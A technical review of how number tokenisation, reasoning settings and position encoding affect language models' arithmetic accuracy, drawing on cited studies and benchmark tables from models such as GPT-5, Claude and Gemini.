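The tokenisers of Claude and Gemini are closed, so the evidence for these models comes from Anthropic's and Google's token-counting services. Adding a d-digit number to a prompt raised Claude Opus 4.1's token count by d/3, rounded up, and Gemini 2.5's by d. A ten-digit number therefore takes four tokens in Claude and ten in Gemini.

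Token counts can't show which end Claude's grouping starts from, since 8302080 takes three tokens either as 830, 208, 0 or as 8, 302, 080. The peak at three can't show this either, because grouping from the left and from the right produces a short token at the same number lengths, only at opposite ends of the number.

The single-digit models made more misalignment errors overall. Bie and colleagues suggest that longer tokens may reduce these errors, and that mixing token lengths cancels part of the benefit. The first suggestion is plausible because a 60-digit number takes 60 single-digit tokens but only 20 three-digit ones, so the model has fewer tokens to align.

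But all three single-digit models come from Google, and none of the three-digit models do. The tokeniser is therefore confounded with everything else that differs between Google's models and those of OpenAI and Anthropic, including the training data. The pattern within GPT-5 avoids this problem because it involves only one model. It is good evidence that the tokeniser affects where mistakes occur, but it provides little evidence about which tokeniser leads to fewer of them.

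### Close carries as independent failures

Bie and colleagues describe close-carry errors with a simple formula. Suppose a model gets each close carry wrong with probability p, regardless of what happened at the others, and makes no other mistakes. Its chance of getting a sum with n close carries right is then

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 2%, a sum with 15 close carries is correct 74% of the time, since 0.98¹⁵ ≈ 0.74. About one column in five is a close carry, so a sum of 75-digit numbers has about 15. A sum of 100-digit numbers has about 20, which lowers the chance of a correct answer to 67%.

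A test of the formula used sums with exactly 15 close carries and set p for each model to match its overall error rate. It then counted how many close carries the model got right before its first mistake. If the errors are independent, the model should get exactly i right and then fail with probability p(1 − p)ⁱ. The counts often came close to this prediction, especially for Gemma 3 27B. Several models made fewer mistakes than predicted at the last close carry, which fits their generally higher accuracy on the lowest digits.

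The formula doesn't include the tokeniser. Other work links addition errors to how models handle carries. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) found that models predict a carry from only the next column of digits, which isn't enough when those digits add up to 9. In *The Shape of Addition* (2026), 93.19% of a model's addition errors were off by one.

Decoding might also contribute to the apparent randomness. Bie and colleagues report neither the temperature nor the reasoning setting for any model. If they sampled at temperature 1, a model that gave the wrong digit a 2% probability at each close carry would produce this pattern, and greedy decoding would have avoided all of those mistakes. If they decoded greedily, the model ranked the wrong digit first. One reply per sum isn't enough to distinguish the two cases.

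### Reasoning tokens and code

The missing reasoning settings matter because they can change scores a great deal. Reasoning models write a long chain of intermediate steps, often hidden from the user, before answering, even when the prompt asks for just the answer. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2026) tested several 2025 models at their highest and lowest reasoning settings. Each task had 500 problems, with numbers of up to 15 significant digits, including decimals and negative numbers. The addition task also included subtraction.

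| Model | Reasoning | Addition correct | Tokens per problem | Multiplication correct | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Minimal | 76.6% | 21 | 14.2% | 21 |
| GPT-5 | High | 98.4% | 3,779 | 97.8% | 8,749 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Minimal | 82.2% | 108 | 20.6% | 101 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Maximal | 91.0% | 4,761 | 42.2% | 11,901 |
| Qwen3 235B | None | 64.4% | 22 | 18.2% | 22 |
| Qwen3 235B | Maximal | 92.0% | 3,899 | 64.2% | 5,789 |
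| GPT OSS 120B | High | 89.4% | 708 | 87.2% | 1,820 |

With the same tokeniser, GPT-5 gained 22 percentage points on addition and 84 on multiplication. It used about 180 times as many tokens on the addition problems. It used even more on harder calculations, averaging 28,086 tokens per exponentiation problem, and still got fewer than half of the exponentiation problems right.

Kreitner and colleagues argue that splitting numbers into several tokens makes reasoning less efficient, and they propose encoding each number as a single token. Longer tokens do shorten every number in the working, but judging by the table, this explains little of the difference in token use between current models. GPT-5 and GPT OSS 120B both use three-digit tokens, yet GPT-5 used five times as many tokens on addition. Qwen3 used about as many as GPT-5. Kreitner and colleagues list Qwen3 among the models with multi-digit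 tokens, although Qwen3 splits numbers mostly into single digits.

The experimenters told the models not to use calculators or code, but they couldn't check whether the closed models used them anyway. They therefore treat those models' scores as an upper bound on what the models can calculate without tools.

Openly allowing code improves accuracy considerably. In the tests by Bie and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution usually added the numbers with a short Python script and did much better than the other models. It still failed when it didn't use the tool or copied the result incorrectly. The tokeniser can still affect the result, because the model has to copy long numbers into the script and out again.

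Code helps most when a model can set up a calculation but can't carry it out. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct turn word problems into formulas and then apply the formulas to new quantities, using greedy decoding. The model wrote a correct formula more than 85% of the time. It reached the right answer in 59.3% of problems with ordinary quantities, but in only 2.3% when the largest quantity had 13 digits.

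In *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026), three Qwen3 models had higher average accuracy when they wrote their solutions as runnable Lean code, and their accuracy fell less as the numbers got longer. The benefit was less consistent for problems with more operations, where the model still has to work out how the quantities relate.

### GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3

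Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, a survey from August 2026 with its own experiments, applies the tokeniser explanation to newer models. Ni tested them at temperature 0 on Number Cookbook, a benchmark of basic tasks such as adding numbers, comparing them and counting their digits. The scores combine 44 pairings of a task with a number format:

| Model | Correct, shorter numbers | Correct, longer numbers |
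|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.6% | 40.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3, minimal thinking | 92.5% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 3, high thinking | 86.4% | 85.0% |

Ni also looked for the greatest length at which each model still got at least 90% of a task right. Claude reached much greater lengths than the others when comparing decimals. GPT-5.4 was strong at comparing whole numbers, and Gemini at counting digits and judging a number's length. Ni attributes these differences to the models' tokenisers, but doesn't document how any of the three splits numbers.

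The explanation fits Gemini best. Gemini 2.5 makes every digit a token, and if Gemini 3 does the same, it can count digits just by counting tokens. The explanation fits GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 less well. Their predecessors, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both use tokens of up to three digits. If the newer models still do, they have similar tokenisers but different strengths. This could be because their tokenisers group digits in different directions or handle decimal points differently, but it could also be because they were trained differently.

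The two Gemini rows are for the same model with different amounts of thinking. More thinking used 21 times as many tokens and lowered the score on shorter numbers by 6.1 points, but it raised the score on longer numbers by 21.6 points. That is almost as large as the 23.2-point gap on longer numbers between GPT-5.4 and Gemini with minimal thinking. A gap of this size between two models therefore need not come from their tokenisers.

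The ranking also changes with the test. GPT-5.4 came last on Number Cookbook but first on the arithmetic questions of another benchmark, NumericBench, with 84.2% against about 77% for Gemini and 71.0% for Claude. Ni also reports that Gemini 3 with minimal thinking scored 26.4% on reworded primary-school maths problems, but trouble with instructions or answer formats seems a more likely cause than poor calculation. Overall, the results are compatible with a tokeniser effect but provide little evidence for one.

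### The same digit tokens, very different scores

If tokenisation were the main influence on arithmetic scores, models with the same way of splitting numbers should perform alike. Zhang's *Tokenization and the Arithmetic Cliff*, an undated web page about models released up to 2024, has a clear counterexample. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct both split numbers into single digits. With greedy decoding and 100 sums per length, they scored:

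| Model | 1 digit | 2 digits | 3 digits | 4 digits | 5 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 100% | 98% | 90% | 76% | 45% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct | 65% | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The smaller model was much more accurate, so neither digit tokens nor size explains the gap. Zhang attributes it to Qwen's training on arithmetic. That is the most likely explanation, but the comparison doesn't isolate it, because the models also differ in architecture and in the rest of their training. SmolLM2 got a third of the one-digit sums wrong, so it may have had trouble with the prompt as well as the addition.

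Accuracy also rose with size among four Qwen2.5 models that split numbers the same way. On ten-digit sums, it was 1% at 0.5 billion parameters, 46% at 1.5 billion, 73% at 7 billion and 88% at 14 billion.

The page also reports that 95% of Qwen2.5's failures occurred at token boundaries. Qwen2.5 uses single-digit tokens, so every digit is next to a boundary and the figure isn't evidence of a tokeniser effect. The page also wrongly lists Llama 3 as splitting numbers into single digits.

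In *Don't Train It, Write It*, a November 2026 experiment, an AI agent wrote new neurons and attention heads directly into the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models without changing their tokeniser. All ten modified models solved every addition problem in the test, 100 at each length, including lengths beyond 12 digits, the longest the agent could run the model on. After ordinary fine-tuning on the same practice material, accuracy still fell as the numbers grew. Digit tokens therefore did not make exact addition impossible, and the original models' difficulty with long sums came from what they had learned. Controlled training runs are needed to show whether digit tokens make exact addition easier to learn.

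### Scores from late 2026

The newest models add much longer numbers correctly. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) tested ten language models on 31 October 2026, using 20 sums at each of five lengths, with one attempt per sum. The models below used their highest reasoning setting. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon ran with default sampling.

| Correct out of 20 | 10 digits | 30 digits | 100 digits | 300 digits | 1,000 digits |
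|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20 | 20 | 19 | 18 | 2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 20 | 20 | 17 | 6 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The three strongest models made no mistakes at 100 digits, the longest length in the February study. The improvement could come from better models, the high reasoning setting or both. With only 20 sums per length, a perfect score is compatible with a true error rate of more than 10%.

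Many of the failures on the longest sums came from replies reaching the token limit rather than from wrong answers. Each reply could use at most 32,768 tokens, including reasoning, and Gemini 4 Argon reached this limit on 8 of its 20 sums with 1,000-digit numbers. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. The tokeniser could play a part, because writing out a 1,000-digit number once takes 1,000 single-digit tokens but only 334 tokens of up to three digits. But the length of a model's working can matter more. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b uses three-digit tokens and still reached the limit on 18 of the 20 sums with 300-digit numbers.

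GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 gave only seven complete wrong answers, which differed from the correct sum in 1 to 637 digits. Mohsenvand doesn't sort them into misalignments and carry errors. The five lengths tested also can't reveal a period of three, because the two that are multiples of three, 30 and 300, differ from the others in size as well. An evaluator would need many sums at neighbouring lengths, such as 299, 300 and 301 digits, to find out whether GPT-5's pattern persists in its successors.

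## What a model must compute for each output token

Baeumel and colleagues trained hundreds of small networks from scratch and changed only the number tokens, because frontier models differ in too many other ways to show how digit tokens affect learning. They argue that a tokeniser sets the task the model learns, as well as preparing the input, because a model has to compute everything in an output token in a single step.

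### One prediction or three

Their example is 347 + 231 = 578. A model with a token for every number up to 999 answers in one prediction, while a digit-level model makes three:

| | Whole-number tokens | Digit tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 347 + 231 = (4 tokens) | 3 4 7 + 2 3 1 = (8 tokens) |
| Output | 578 | 5 7 8 |
| Choices | One among 1,000 | Three among 10 |
| Chance of guessing the answer | 1/1,000 | 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/1,000 |
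| Loss when guessing | 6.91 | 2.30 + 2.30 + 2.30 = 6.91 |

Training reduces the loss, which is −ln p for each output token, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Random guessing succeeds equally often with both tokenisers and has the same total loss.

The training signal differs, though. Suppose the whole-number model gives 578 a probability of 10%. Its loss is 2.30 whether the other 90% goes to 579, which is nearly right, or to 102, which has every digit wrong. Suppose the digit-level model is certain of the 5 and the 7 but gives the 8 only 10%. Its three losses are 0, 0 and 2.30. The total is the same, but all of it comes from the units digit, so training corrects only that prediction.

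During training, the digit-level model also receives the correct earlier digits, even where it would have predicted them incorrectly. A mistake in one digit therefore doesn't disrupt its training on the next.

### Varying input and output tokens separately

An ordinary tokeniser splits questions and answers in the same way, so testing with one can't show whether the question's split or the answer's split matters. Baeumel and colleagues chose the split for each independently, which gave four combinations. In one mixed combination, the model reads the tokens 3, 4, 7, +, 2, 3, 1, = and writes 578 as a single token.

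Each network was a transformer with four layers and about 3.4 million parameters. It learned to add pairs of numbers whose sum was at most 999, and only the answer tokens counted towards the loss. For each combination, Baeumel and colleagues tried 18 training settings (three learning rates times six strengths of weight decay, which shrinks the network's weights) with ten random seeds each. This gave 720 runs of up to 200,000 steps, with 256 sums per step.

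In the main experiment they wrote every number backwards, so 347 + 231 = 578 became 743 + 132 = 875. The network then writes the units first, as people do on paper, and never has to anticipate a carry. They also repeated the experiment with the digits in normal order. These are the average scores of the best saved networks, five per combination for reversed digits and four for normal order:

| Input | Output | Correct, digits reversed | Correct, normal order |
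|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Digits | 100% | 100% |
| Digits | Whole number | 98.9% | 95.7% |
| Whole numbers | Digits | 98.6% | 100% |
| Whole numbers | Whole number | 85.3% | 89.9% |

The test used 500 sums that the networks had not seen in training. Only about 500,000 different sums fit the limits, and a full training run draws 51 million, so each of the other sums came up about 50 times or more. The test therefore shows whether a network can answer a few missing sums after training on all the others.

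Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the output tokens cause the difference. Their main evidence is the learning curves of all four combinations, trained with the same learning rate and weight decay. With reversed digits, the all-digit networks reached full accuracy quickly with every seed, while the all-whole-number networks learned less reliably. The curves of the mixed networks resembled those of the unmixed networks with the same output tokens.

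The amount of training per token is a more likely reason for this than the length of the token list. In a full run, each whole number is the correct output about 51,000 times, while each digit is the correct output about 15 million times. All the networks chose from the same 1,003 tokens, so the length of the list doesn't explain it. *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?* (2026) also found that a long list does little harm by itself. Expanding a small text model's output list from 256 to 4,096 entries, with the added entries never correct, left its loss almost unchanged (2.259 and 2.264).

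The all-whole-number networks learned roughly how large the answers were. With reversed digits, they got the hundreds digit right in 96.4% of sums, the tens digit in 92.2% and the units digit in 85.7%. Nearly every wrong answer therefore had a wrong units digit, and about half had the correct tens digit.

### How much the input tokens matter

The learning curves support the conclusion better than the table of best networks does. The two kinds of network that write whole numbers differed only in their input, so they should score about the same if only the output mattered. With reversed digits, they scored 98.9% and 85.3%.

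With reversed digits, accuracy was low only when both the input and the output used whole numbers. Switching the output from whole numbers to digits raised accuracy by 7.2 points on average, and switching the input raised it by 7.5. In normal order, switching the output helped more, adding 7.2 points compared with 2.9 for the input.

Some of this variation is noise. For a network that reads and writes whole numbers, reversing the digits only renames the tokens, so 347 becomes token 743 and the task stays the same. Yet the best all-whole-number networks scored 85.3% in one experiment and 89.9% in the other, a 4.6-point difference that must come from chance or from the selection of runs. The effect of the input is much larger than this with reversed digits, at 13.6 points, but only slightly larger in normal order, at 5.8 points.

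The learning curves come from a learning rate of 0.0001, but the five best networks with digit input and whole-number output all used 0.001. Digit input may therefore help most at settings that the main comparison leaves out. Baeumel and colleagues publish all 720 runs as curves but don't list the final scores, so an average over every run isn't available. The table of best networks shows the accuracy each combination can reach in the best of its 180 runs, while the curves show how reliably it learns at one setting.

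Digit input could make the task easier, because a network that reads each number as a single token has to learn that 347, 207 and 917 all end in 7, while one that reads digits uses the same vector for every 7. The experiment supports the claim that digit tokens in the answer make addition easier to learn, and that digit tokens in the question probably help when the answer is a single token.

### Reading the answer from inside the network

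Baeumel and colleagues also tested what the networks had computed by the time they reached the equals sign. They trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a digit of the answer from a network's internal activity. Random guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

With reversed digits, what the probes could recover depended on the output tokens. In networks that write digits, the probes could recover the units, which come first, but did little better than chance on the tens and hundreds. In networks that write whole numbers, the probes could recover all three digits by the last layer, though a simple probe recovered the units less well in the all-whole-number networks.

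This result is better evidence for the output argument than the accuracy table is, but it is partly expected. A network about to write 578 as one token has to distinguish it from 568 and 579, so information about every digit must be present in some form. A network that writes one digit per token can compute the tens digit later. A failed probe doesn't prove the information is missing, since the network may store it in a form the probe can't read.

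During training, the loss on a later token also changes what the network computes at earlier steps, because later steps can reuse earlier internal results. Training can therefore reward a digit-level model for working out later digits early, so Baeumel and colleagues go too far when they explain the pattern by saying there is no such reward. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, measured this influence by training some transformers with it switched off. On an artificial task that rewards preparation, those transformers did little better than a model that always answers zero, while normally trained ones made only small errors. In ordinary text, they found little such preparation in small models but more in larger ones. The small addition networks could have prepared later digits too, but didn't need to when the digits were reversed.

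### Why normal digit order requires looking ahead

A digit-level model writing in normal order has to produce the most significant digit first, although carries start from the least significant. In 147 + 255 = 402, the units add up to 12, so a carry raises the tens from 9 to 10, and a second carry raises the hundreds from 3 to 4. The model therefore has to take the units into account before it can write the 4.

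With the digits reversed, the same sum is written 741 + 552 = 204. The model writes 2 for the units, then 0 for the tens and 4 for the hundreds, and every carry comes from a column it has already added.

Baeumel and colleagues ran their probes again on the networks trained in normal order. This table shows how often the probes could read the later digits in the last layer, before the network had written anything:

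| Network | Second digit, reversed | Second digit, normal | Third digit, reversed | Third digit, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit input, digit output | 11% | 29% | 10% | 13% |
| Whole-number input, digit output | 12% | 69% | 18% | 56% |

Both kinds of network wrote digits and got every test sum right in normal order, so the later digits became more readable when the task required looking ahead. However, the networks need only the carry from the tens column, not the whole tens digit. With random digits, the carry alone is enough to guess the tens digit correctly about 19% of the time. The all-digit networks therefore held somewhat more than the carry, and the networks with whole-number input held much more. The difference between them is another effect of the input tokens, since both write their answers in the same way.

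*The Lookahead Limitation* argues that larger models use only the next column to the right to predict a carry. If that column adds up to 8 or less, they predict no carry, and if it adds up to 10 or more, they predict one. If it adds up to 9, the carry depends on columns further right, so this rule does no better than chance.

*The Lookahead Limitation* calculates that a model following this rule would get the first digit right 97.4% of the time. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which both use single-digit tokens, scored between 94.6% and 98.0%. The 97.4% figure is too high for random digits, because it assumes that all 19 possible column sums are equally likely. A sum of 9 is the most common and occurs in 10% of columns, so the rule would be right 95% of the time. Gemma scored above 95% with and without a worked example, and Mistral did with one, so the models seem to do slightly better than chance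 when the column adds up to 9.

Sums sorted by carry pattern give stronger evidence. Both models had trouble with the first digit when the tens digits added up to 9, whether or not the units digits produced a carry, and did well on the other patterns.

Three-digit tokens make the problem less common but don't remove it. Llama 3 can write 402 as one token, so it doesn't have to choose the 4 before the other digits. But in 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016, it has to write 223 before 016. The hundreds digits add up to 9, and a carry from the tens makes 10, which carries into the last digit of 223. On sums like this one, Llama 3's accuracy fell sharply on the last digit of the first token. Most of GPT-3.5's off-by-one errors were in the same place.

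### Training from scratch and prompting a finished model

The comma experiments changed the prompt of an already trained model, while Baeumel and colleagues changed the tokens during training. The comma results therefore don't necessarily contradict the output argument, even though GPT-3.5 improved much less when only its answers used the better grouping than when the question was regrouped too.

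A network trained from scratch to read whole numbers and write digits can learn to convert one to the other during training. GPT-3.5 had only a few examples in a prompt, which don't change its weights, so its result doesn't show how well a network could learn to convert between digit groupings through training.

The two experiments also changed different properties of the output. Commas moved the boundaries between GPT-3.5's tokens, but the model still wrote up to three digits per token. The small networks' output tokens shrank from three digits to one. The GPT-3.5 result is therefore not evidence for or against the claim that smaller output tokens make learning easier.

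### Larger models

Networks with 3.4 million parameters are tiny by current standards, and output tokens can affect larger ones differently. In *Over-Tokenized Transformer*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of input and output tokens separately in models that learned an artificial language of three characters. Having to predict three characters at a time reduced accuracy at 2.4 million parameters but improved it at 85 million. Huang and colleagues suggest that the harder predictions are too difficult for a small model but give a larger one a more detailed training signal.

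Three-character inputs helped the models at both sizes, whereas whole-number inputs made addition harder. These results aren't directly comparable, because the artificial language has only 27 three-character combinations and the models still received a new input for every character, so they lost no detail.

Size alone doesn't make whole-number addition reliable. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained transformers of about 300 million parameters on sums with every number as a single token. With AdamW, a common training algorithm, one run learned to solve new sums, but another with a different random seed never did. Both saw the roughly 500,000 possible sums about 1,000 times.

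Fu and colleagues also trained models on numbers of up to nine digits, using the same three-digit tokens. Each output token is then the sum of two groups plus any carry, with only the last three digits kept:

c = (a + b + carry) mod 1000

For example, 700 + 600 gives 300 and a carry. The output tokens are as large as before, but the models now developed similar internal representations of numbers with both training algorithms tested. These representations captured remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, which help in working out the last digits of a sum. The size of the output tokens therefore does not fully determine what a network learns. The longer sums also offered far more variety than the 500,000 short ones, which may have helped.

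Large models can add well with multi-digit tokens. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 98% of all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, writing each answer as one token. It had far more parameters and training data than the small networks and added shorter numbers, so its score doesn't show whether single-digit tokens would have made learning easier.

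Direct tests on large models are difficult because those models use one tokeniser for both input and output. *SpeLLM* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2025) offers a possible starting point. It converts four pretrained models to predict several characters at once, with a separate predictor for each character, while keeping the ordinary input tokens. But the converted models were trained to imitate the originals, so they may have inherited patterns from the original output tokens.

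Whole-number output requires a network to work out every digit in one step and gives the digits a single shared loss. Either change could make learning harder, and the small networks don't separate their effects. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) describes FoNE, an encoding that stores a number in one token but reads out each digit separately. Training a small network to predict three digits in one step, with a separate predictor and loss for each, would show which change matters more.

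### Training after next-token prediction

The output argument applies to training in which every correct token contributes its own loss. Developers usually train models further, often with reinforcement learning that rewards a correct final answer. If the reward depends only on the final answer, the wrong answers 579 and 102 earn the same reward, even when the model writes single digits. The model then no longer gets separate feedback on each digit, although it keeps what it learned earlier.

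Written working also changes the task, because a model that first adds the columns from right to left can work out every carry before it writes the first digit of the answer. Baeumel and colleagues tested neither case, so their results provide little evidence about how much output tokens still matter in a reasoning model.

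## Digit tokens and generalisation to longer numbers

Baeumel and colleagues tested their small networks on sums no longer than those in training. Length generalisation is a harder test that requires solving problems with longer numbers than any in the training data. Addition works the same way at every length, so a model that had fully learned the method would pass. Single-digit tokens make the method easier to learn, but models that use them still often fail on numbers only a few digits longer than the longest they trained on.

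### Why ten tokens are easier to learn from than a thousand

To add column by column, a model needs the sum of every pair of tokens that can appear in the same column. There are 10 × 10 = 100 pairs of single digits, counting 7 + 6 and 6 + 7 separately, and 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 pairs of three-digit groups. Allowing for a carry from the column to the right doubles both figures.

Longer tokens also leave fewer columns to practise on. This table shows how often each pair comes up, on average, in 100,000 sums of two six-digit numbers:

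| Digits per token | Possible pairs | Columns per sum | Average appearances of each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 6 | 6,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 3 | 30 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 2 | 0.2 |

With three-digit tokens, most pairs never come up at all.

Digit tokens also make it easier for a model to reuse what it has learned. In every column, 7 + 6 gives 3 and a carry, so practice on the units column can help with the millions column, and the same rule covers columns that never occurred in training. Groups of three digits also follow a common rule, but numbers of up to eight digits have at most three groups, and the third from the right never holds more than two digits.

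The counts overstate the difficulty of three-digit tokens, because a network doesn't have to memorise a million separate sums. The remainder patterns that Fu and colleagues found in models with three-digit tokens apply to many pairs at once. But a network still has to learn such patterns from examples, and it sees each three-digit token far less often than each single digit.

In ordinary text, larger vocabularies tend to suit larger models, because a longer token can have a more precise meaning. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Number Cookbook* that numbers differ from ordinary text in three ways. Any two number tokens can be joined to make another valid number, as 3 and 7 make 37, so each extra digit allowed in a token multiplies the number of possible tokens by ten. Number tokens are also about equally common, whereas a small share of words makes up most of a text. Finally, predicting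 the next number token often requires a calculation.

### One, two or three digits per token

Yang and colleagues tested this by training models from scratch with one, two or three digits per token. They grouped the digits of whole numbers from the right, so the groups always lined up, which avoided the mismatch that lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy. Each model learned a single task from about 10 million problems for each number length, where that many existed.

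The models with 0.1 and 0.9 billion parameters trained on numbers of one to eight digits. The 3-billion-parameter model trained on numbers of up to 40 digits. Scoring was by exact match, with these results for whole-number addition:

| Model size | Lengths in training | Result on those lengths | Result on longer numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.9 billion | 1 to 8 digits | One and two digits per token about equal, three poor | One digit per token clearly best, three poor |
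| 3 billion | 1 to 40 digits | One and two about equal, three lower | One and two about equal, three partly successful but lower |

The 0.9-billion-parameter model also learned to add decimals and to multiply whole numbers. It did best with single-digit tokens on both tasks, at the trained lengths and at longer ones.

Rare pairs can't fully explain the poor three-digit results. The training data included about 30 million sums with six to eight digits, enough for each pair of three-digit tokens to appear roughly 30 times. A model with 0.9 billion parameters still did badly, so evidently either it needed more examples or the larger set of tokens was hard to learn for some other reason.

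Yang and colleagues conclude that larger models handle longer tokens better. That may be right, but their largest model was also given numbers five times as long, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes. Three-digit tokens did not perform best at any model size.

They also tried cutting numbers at random places, into tokens of up to two or three digits. This gave better results on longer numbers than regular groups of the same maximum length, but worse results than single digits. The random cuts produce some shorter tokens and stop a model from relying on one fixed pattern. Either effect could explain the improvement.

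Yang and colleagues sampled answers at temperature 0.6 instead of decoding greedily, and drew only from the most likely tokens that together held 90% of the probability. A token with more than 90% of the probability was therefore always chosen, so chance affected only the less certain steps. Sampling may have widened the gaps somewhat, because a model that has learned addition poorly is uncertain more often.

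### Base 10, base 100 and base 1000

A three-digit token works like one digit in base 1000. In that base, 8302080 has three digits, 8, 302 and 80, because it equals 8 × 1000² + 302 × 1000 + 80. Zhou, Wang and colleagues used this idea to compare bases 10, 100 and 1000 in *Scaling Behavior for Large Language Models regarding Numeral Systems* (2024). They worked with five sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

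For each base and size, they trained one set of models from random weights and fine-tuned another from the published Pythia models. The training sets ranged from 8,192 to 524,288 problems, spread as evenly as possible over every pairing of lengths from one to ten digits.

Exact-match accuracy on multiplication was too low to show any differences, so the paper also reports two measures that give partial credit. One compares the size of the answer with the size of the correct result. The other counts how many digits must be changed, removed or added to correct the answer. An answer with one wrong digit out of eight scores 7/8.

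Models trained from scratch needed fewer examples to reach a given score in base 10 than in base 100 or base 1000. Increasing model size did not close this gap. Zhou and colleagues attribute the gap to token frequency, since each base-10 token appeared at least ten times as often as a typical token in the larger bases.

Token frequency is also uneven in base 1000, where the tokens from 0 to 9 were about ten times as common as the rest. One explanation is that when a number is split into groups of three digits from the right, the first group has only one digit about a third of the time, and only nine tokens (1 to 9) cover those cases. This is simpler than the explanation Zhou and colleagues suggest, which is a cause in number theory.

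After fine-tuning, the three bases no longer differed much on addition. Pythia's original tokeniser uses multi-digit tokens, which gave the larger bases an initial advantage. Scores were also close to 100%, which left little room for a difference and may explain part of the similarity. On multiplication, base 10 stayed ahead even after fine-tuning, so the paper's summary that fine-tuned models perform very similarly fits only the addition results well.

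Both studies trained models on the same number of problems with every tokeniser, but a problem contains more tokens when each digit is a separate token. The digit-level models therefore used more computation per problem and received more separate losses. Zhou and colleagues also packed their problems into blocks of 2,048 tokens, so the base-10 data filled more blocks and probably led to more training steps. Their results show that models with digit tokens learn more from a given set of sums, but not that they learn more from a given amount of computation.

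### What the models do past the trained length

Zhou and colleagues also tested a fine-tuned model with 1.4 billion parameters, whose training had covered numbers of up to ten digits. They gave it 5,000 sums in which one number had 11 to 15 digits and the other had one to five, and it got none right.

The fine-tuned models' errors followed a pattern of dropping the last digit of the first number. Given 83186863480 + 3, a base-10 model answered 8318686351, which is the first ten digits plus 3. Given 39682995318 + 2, it answered 3968299534, which is the first ten digits plus 2, plus the carry from 8 + 2. The model could calculate a carry at the new eleventh digit, but it added the second number one place too far to the left.

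Models trained from scratch lined up the digits less well. One answered 26350789807 + 1 with 2635079091, as if it had dropped the last digit and added 1 in three columns.

The base-1000 model did better at 11 digits. After fine-tuning, it got 90% of sums right when one number had 11 digits and the other had one to eight. Ten-digit and 11-digit numbers both take four tokens in base 1000, so the model had already trained on four-token numbers. Accuracy fell quickly to zero once a number needed a fifth token, at 13 digits.

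That 90% is weaker than it looks, because the second number was too short to reach the fourth group. For example, in 18,419,335,384 + 73,677,341 the model only has to copy the 18, unless a carry reaches it. The result still shows that a test just past the trained length can favour longer tokens simply because the longer number fits in the same number of tokens.

### Position encoding

A model that adds long numbers has to find the digits in the same column. It does this through attention, the operation that lets each token use information from earlier ones. Most models also have a position encoding, which provides each token's position for attention to use. Ni lists position encoding as a separate cause of weak arithmetic alongside tokenisation, the number vectors and the training data.

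Qwen3 already uses digit tokens, so it is a good test of whether they alone let a model generalise to longer numbers. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on addition with numbers of up to 20 digits. The model scored 76.12% on those lengths and 0% at 21 and 22 digits.

A later experiment in the same paper added a position marker to each digit based on its column, following an earlier method called Abacus. Accuracy rose to 91.80% on the trained lengths, 72.85% at 21 and 22 digits and 34.20% at 23 and 24. The marker shows which digits line up but doesn't add them, so a large part of the original failure came from difficulty lining up the digits. Accuracy still fell as the numbers got longer, which suggests that alignment wasn't the only problem.

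Yang and colleagues compared three ways of handling position in models with 0.1 billion parameters:

- RoPE, which most current open models use, rotates each token's internal vectors by an angle that depends on its position.
- ALiBi reduces attention to a token the further back it is.
- NoPE adds no position information. The model can work out the order only from the fact that each token sees just the ones before it.

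After training on numbers of one to eight digits, the models with ALiBi and NoPE handled longer numbers better than the model with RoPE. This held for whole numbers, decimals, fractions and scientific notation. In whole-number addition, the RoPE model's accuracy fell from nearly 100% at eight digits to 0% at nine. At nine digits, its answers were about one digit too short on average, and only about half of their digits were right.

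When a model is trained on sums of up to eight digits, two rules fit the data equally well. The first is to line up the digits, add them and carry. The second is to do the same but never write an answer longer than any seen in training. Yang and colleagues argue that RoPE makes the second rule easier to learn.

RoPE's sensitivity to position is also useful. When the training set had only a million sums, the RoPE model got 97% of the digits right on eight-digit sums, against 78% for NoPE and 23% for ALiBi. Precise position information helped the model learn the trained lengths quickly but made it worse at longer ones.

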